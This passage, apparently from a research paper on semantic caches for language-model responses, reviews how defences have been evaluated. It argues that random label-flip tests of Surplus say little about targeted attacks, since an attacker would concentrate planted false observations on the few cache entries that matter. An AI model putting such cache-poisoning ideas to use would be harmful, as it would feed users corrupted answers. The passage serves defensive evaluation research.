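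Published comparisons of defences have not yet tested caches that limit the error rate. *Similarity Is Not Validity* compares its method with seven others and *LaCache* with three, but none is a cache of this kind. When Cui and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of the labels at random, Surplus stayed within its limits, but its average hit rate was 7.4% with 5% flipped and 5.1% with 10%. An attacker would concentrate false observations on the few entries that matter to the attack, while random errors are spread across the whole cache, so this result is little evidence of how Surplus or vCache would cope with planted queries.
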